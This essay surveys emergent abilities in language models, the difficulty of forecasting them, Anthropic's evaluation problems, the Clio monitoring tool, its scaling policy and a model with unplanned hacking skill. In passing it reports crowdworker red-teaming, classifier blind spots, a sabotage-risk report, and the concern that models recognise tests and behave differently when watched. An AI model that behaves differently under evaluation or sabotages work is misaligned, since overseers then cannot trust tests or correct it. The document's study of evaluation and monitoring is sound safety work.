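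Liu, Xue and colleagues have since disputed the 22-billion-parameter threshold in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*. A fixed threshold was unlikely to last, because Wei and colleagues had already reported that a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored close to chance, possibly because of PaLM's better training data. The threshold is best read as a finding about one family of models in early 2023.

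### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

AI safety researchers debated a version of this argument online in September 2022. The BIG-bench team had found seven tasks on which scores jumped while the probability of the right answer rose smoothly. Some researchers took this to mean that developers could watch such probabilities for early signs of dangerous behaviour. One researcher thought that Anthropic's 2022 paper gave a less accurate picture than these smooth curves did.

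A sceptic asked the proponents to name the point on a smooth curve at which the score would jump. He also complained that nobody had shown the curves for tasks without a jump, which might look just as smooth. If so, a smooth curve would not help anyone predict a jump. The proponents then claimed only to predict whether a behaviour would appear, not when. Another participant suggested hiding a large model's scores and asking someone to predict them from smaller models, which would have been a fair test.

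Wei and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. They conceded in their original paper that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they found that loss improved on six BIG-bench tasks while the scores stayed flat. But the improvement in loss did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Wei later defended the idea on two grounds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One is that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is little use to them even if a metric gives it partial credit. Many harms also depend on complete success. A program that gets 95% of a cyberattack right may do no damage, and a regulator needs to know when the whole attack will work.

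This shows why the jump matters, but not that it is unpredictable. A developer who could forecast the chance of getting each token right could also estimate the chance of getting all of them right. Wei's second argument was that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure on small models to predict exact success in a large one. He also pointed to tasks, such as converting text from the phonetic alphabet, on which the loss itself changes sharply.

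Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). She said the critics had not explained how to tell which metrics would show a jump, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the critique but told the magazine, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." Ganguli does not seem to have replied publicly, although he and Koyejo co-authored a paper with others in 2025.

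### Later attempts to predict task scores

The critics, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, later investigated why forecasting was still so hard. With Schoelkopf and other colleagues, they studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests for *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" traces how a model's score is calculated. The first step is to take the probability the model gives to the right answer out of everything it might write. On one science exam, this probability rose closely in line with computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The next step considers only the answer options listed in the question, which reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship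 further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and its closest rival 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 30%. The larger model has doubled its probability for the right option but now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change as well. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not solve this problem, so a metric can produce a smooth-looking curve without making the next model's score predictable.

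Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorted 46 tasks by how scores changed with scale and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The rest included tasks on which scores jumped suddenly, fell, moved up and down, or showed no trend. This supports the 2022 paper's broader claim that developers can't predict specific abilities, even if its examples of jumps were weaker than they looked.

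Researchers have made some progress in predicting abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, so small models can provide a usable trend before they appear able to do a task. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), ability also tracks loss across different model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. But developers often change their data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that training a model further after it has learned to predict text can shift its scores substantially, with no change in the computing power spent on the first stage.

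Whether a jump appears also depends partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its data. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed badly. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained just one model at each size could easily see a jump in performance.

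The two groups remained when the researchers used loss instead of exact match, so the metric did not create them. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split on MMLU. They reset the final layers of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it each time on the same mixture of news and exam questions. Some versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly all versions of a model three times larger learned the format. This suggests that part of a jump on MMLU may come from learning the answer format.

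These models were small, and resetting a few layers is only a low-compute substitute for training a large model from scratch many times. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, though, even a perfect forecast could give only the odds that a new model will have an ability, and a company that trains its largest model once will see only one of the possible outcomes.

The 2022 paper recommended looking for early signs inside models, and one recent result is encouraging. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined copies of five small, openly available models saved at different points in training. All five suddenly learned to copy repeated sequences after about 2.1 billion tokens of text. A simpler component that tracks the previous token had already strengthened in the saved copy before that. The researchers knew to watch this component because earlier work had explained how models copy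 text. To get the same warning about an ability such as hacking, a developer would first have to find out which components that ability depends on.

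## How have Ganguli and Anthropic since tried to find capabilities they did not expect?

Since 2022, Ganguli's work has shifted from testing models before release to studying how people use them afterwards. Separately, Anthropic's policy has moved from tests scheduled by computing power towards written arguments that a model is safe.

### Tests that mislead the people who run them

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Liane Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers try to draw harmful replies from Anthropic's models, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. None of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. Ganguli and Lovitt, who led the project, concluded that the space of possible harms is "unknown and unbounded".

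In October 2023 Ganguli, Clark and two colleagues described Anthropic's trouble with evaluations in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*. Labelling the options (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher had seemed to jump. That is far too little to explain Gopher's jump, but it could decide whether a model meets a rule's fixed pass mark. They also found mislabelled questions, and warned that laboratories prompt their models differently and that some models may have seen the questions in training.

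The social bias test with the grandfather and the Uber misled them more badly. One of Anthropic's best engineers spent a week setting it up, and some models then scored exactly 0, meaning no bias. The team was pleased until one of the test's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. The same mistake could hide a dangerous ability, because a model that doesn't answer also looks unable to do the task.

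The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether Anthropic's models could do things like copy themselves or gather resources, and it kept some details of its method from the company to protect the test. When Anthropic's staff read the final report, they realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour, because they knew more about getting the models to perform near their limits. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the auditors didn't know how to prompt it. Letting the company help would reduce the second risk but make the auditors somewhat less independent.

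Ganguli and his co-authors had more success using models to write new tests, which took minutes instead of days or months. This approach comes closest to the 2022 paper's call for tools that search for new abilities. But people still had to check the questions, and a test written by a model can contain its biases and made-up information.

They concluded that robust evaluations are extremely hard to build and run, and that effective governance depends on them. A government that writes evaluations into law therefore relies on something even a well-funded developer struggles to get right. The authors asked governments to fund research on evaluation and to prefer one good test to ten poor ones.

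### How Clio works

When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, Ganguli's team was still trying to guess from tests how people would use it. Thousands of people, and later millions, then used it for purposes the team couldn't see. In her profile of the team in The Verge, Field traces Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying real conversations, to this lack of visibility. Ganguli told her that the difficulty was balancing insight against privacy, since it is easy to have plenty of either without the other.

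Alex Tamkin proposed Clio and built a first version with Ganguli, and Miles McCain built the system that could handle large numbers of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool first extracts features from each conversation. Ordinary software counts the turns, while a Claude model briefly summarizes what the user wanted and leaves out private details.

Clio then turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. K-means, a standard method, sorts the summaries into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. For a large sample, k can be many thousands. Because nobody has to name the topics beforehand, the method can find uses that nobody expected.

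Next, a model uses a sample of summaries from each group to write a title and description. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes descriptions that still contain private information. Finally, Clio arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to a topic as specific as dark comedy.

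Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To check the results, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, which matter most for safety, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations.

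### What the safety classifiers had missed

Anthropic already used classifiers, which automatically flag harmful conversations, but Clio could compare many accounts at once. It found a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, in which users asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated they found a coordinated spam operation and banned the accounts.

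The researchers also used Clio to check the classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the researchers examined the groups where they didn't. The classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

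This comparison assumes Claude's ratings are correct, although they largely agreed with human judgement in a review of 200 conversations. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got anything harmful, because Claude may have refused.

Anthropic used Clio in a similar way after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested the model beforehand but accepted that it couldn't anticipate every risk. Its safety staff grouped conversations in which Claude controlled a computer, and used what they found to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

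Safety work of this kind lacks some of the privacy protections of the research version. Staff skip the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, though Anthropic restricts who may see the results. Staff also keep small groups, which the research version drops to protect privacy, because dropping them would hide a handful of people doing something dangerous.

### What conversations cannot show

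Clio analyzes only conversations with Claude. It can show that many people ask for medical advice, but not whether they followed the advice or got better. McCain told Field that this leaves the team "to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be".

Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. This limit is serious because one person using an unexpected ability could do great harm without producing enough similar conversations for Clio to group together. Clio is much better at finding unexpected uses that have become common, and it can find them only after a model has been released.

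Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for most of this evidence. Ganguli told Field that his team's job is to publish "inconvenient truths", and the paper on Clio reports embarrassing failures of the company's own filters. But Anthropic must approve the team's work, and when Field visited, the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which outside researchers study aggregate data on how people use Claude. It again drops small groups from the results, so the pilot is better suited to studying common uses than rare dangers.

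### The case for monitoring after release

In March 2025 Ganguli and nine researchers from other companies and universities argued that AI testing should learn from older industries. One of the nine was Sanmi Koyejo, senior author of the paper that had called emergent abilities a mirage. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) names open-endedness as one reason these systems are unusually hard to evaluate. People also use medicines and computers for purposes their makers didn't intend, but developers often deliberately build generative AI to support a wide range of uses. That makes it hard to say exactly what a test should measure, so researchers fall back on vague targets like "general intelligence".

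Researchers from both sides of the disagreement over abrupt jumps still agreed about open-endedness. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Deborah Raji of Berkeley led the work, so Ganguli deserves only part of the credit for the argument.

They want monitoring of AI systems after release to supplement earlier tests, as it does in medicine. Doctors and manufacturers in the United States report suspected side effects to official databases. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials changed their dosing advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17. Similarly, if monitoring showed that people often misunderstood AI-written code that ran correctly, developers could add a test of whether the code is easy to read.

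Weidinger and colleagues cite Clio as a promising source of such lessons. But the law requires drug companies to report harm, while Anthropic chose to build Clio and decides which results to publish. Monitoring that depends on each developer's goodwill will probably be weakest at the companies that most need it.

### From conversations to agents

Clio was designed for conversations, but people increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In 2026 Ganguli's team studied millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in software that developers had connected to Claude. According to Anthropic, the team examined how much autonomy people give agents, how this changes with experience, which fields the agents work in and whether their actions are risky.

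The study partly closes the gap between what is said in a conversation and what happens as a result. If an agent deletes a file or sends a message, the record shows an action as well as advice. It still may not show whether the file mattered or what the recipient did next. The team has also begun asking people directly. Nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study of what they hope for and fear from AI. Their answers can describe effects that never appear in a conversation, though people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

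### How company policy changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy belongs to Anthropic as a company, not to Ganguli's team. It covers catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and explicitly leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The higher levels described systems nobody had built, so Anthropic admitted it was "building the airplane while flying it", almost the same image Ganguli and his co-authors had used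 in 2022.

The policy required new tests whenever a model's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements made after training. The tests were supposed to include a safety buffer, so that a model that passed should stay below the danger line even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, the company would have some room to keep training while it ran them.

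Frequent testing under this schedule reduces the risk from abrupt jumps, but the buffer requires the kind of forecast that the 2022 paper had called unreliable. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought the danger was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That judgement was closer to the mirage critics' view than to the 2022 paper's emphasis on jumps.

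The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. That may improve each test, but it also allows more time for a new ability to appear unnoticed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, the company concedes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its recommendations for the industry include making a strong argument that a model is safe, which can draw on a combination of tests, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of these recommendations alone, because if one company paused while its rivals continued,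 the least careful developers might set the pace.

The newer approach better reflects what a test can prove, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Judging whether an argument is strong enough takes expertise and access, whereas anyone can check whether a company ran a test on time. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like, and it wants independent bodies to eventually judge whether the arguments are strong enough.

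A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. No test can measure either condition directly. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution.

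Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Abrupt jumps are therefore still a concern in the company's own risk assessment four years after Ganguli's paper. The report also lists the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a problem the 2022 paper didn't discuss. If a model behaves differently during tests, even a well-designed evaluation can give the wrong answer.

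### An ability nobody had trained for

The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a capability that its developer did not set out to create. When Anthropic announced the model, the company said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

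This supports the 2022 paper's claim that general progress can bring specific dangers. It is weaker evidence that such dangers are unforeseeable. Good programmers have much of the knowledge that hacking requires, and people had worried about AI hacking for years. Testing before release worked here because Anthropic already knew to test for hacking.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the decision in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

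A pause on general release gives the company time, but it also leaves Ganguli's team without the public conversations it has learned to use as evidence. Anthropic can still watch its own staff and agents, and its July policy includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic could learn a good deal from this about how a model behaves inside an AI company, but little about what millions of other people would try to do with it.
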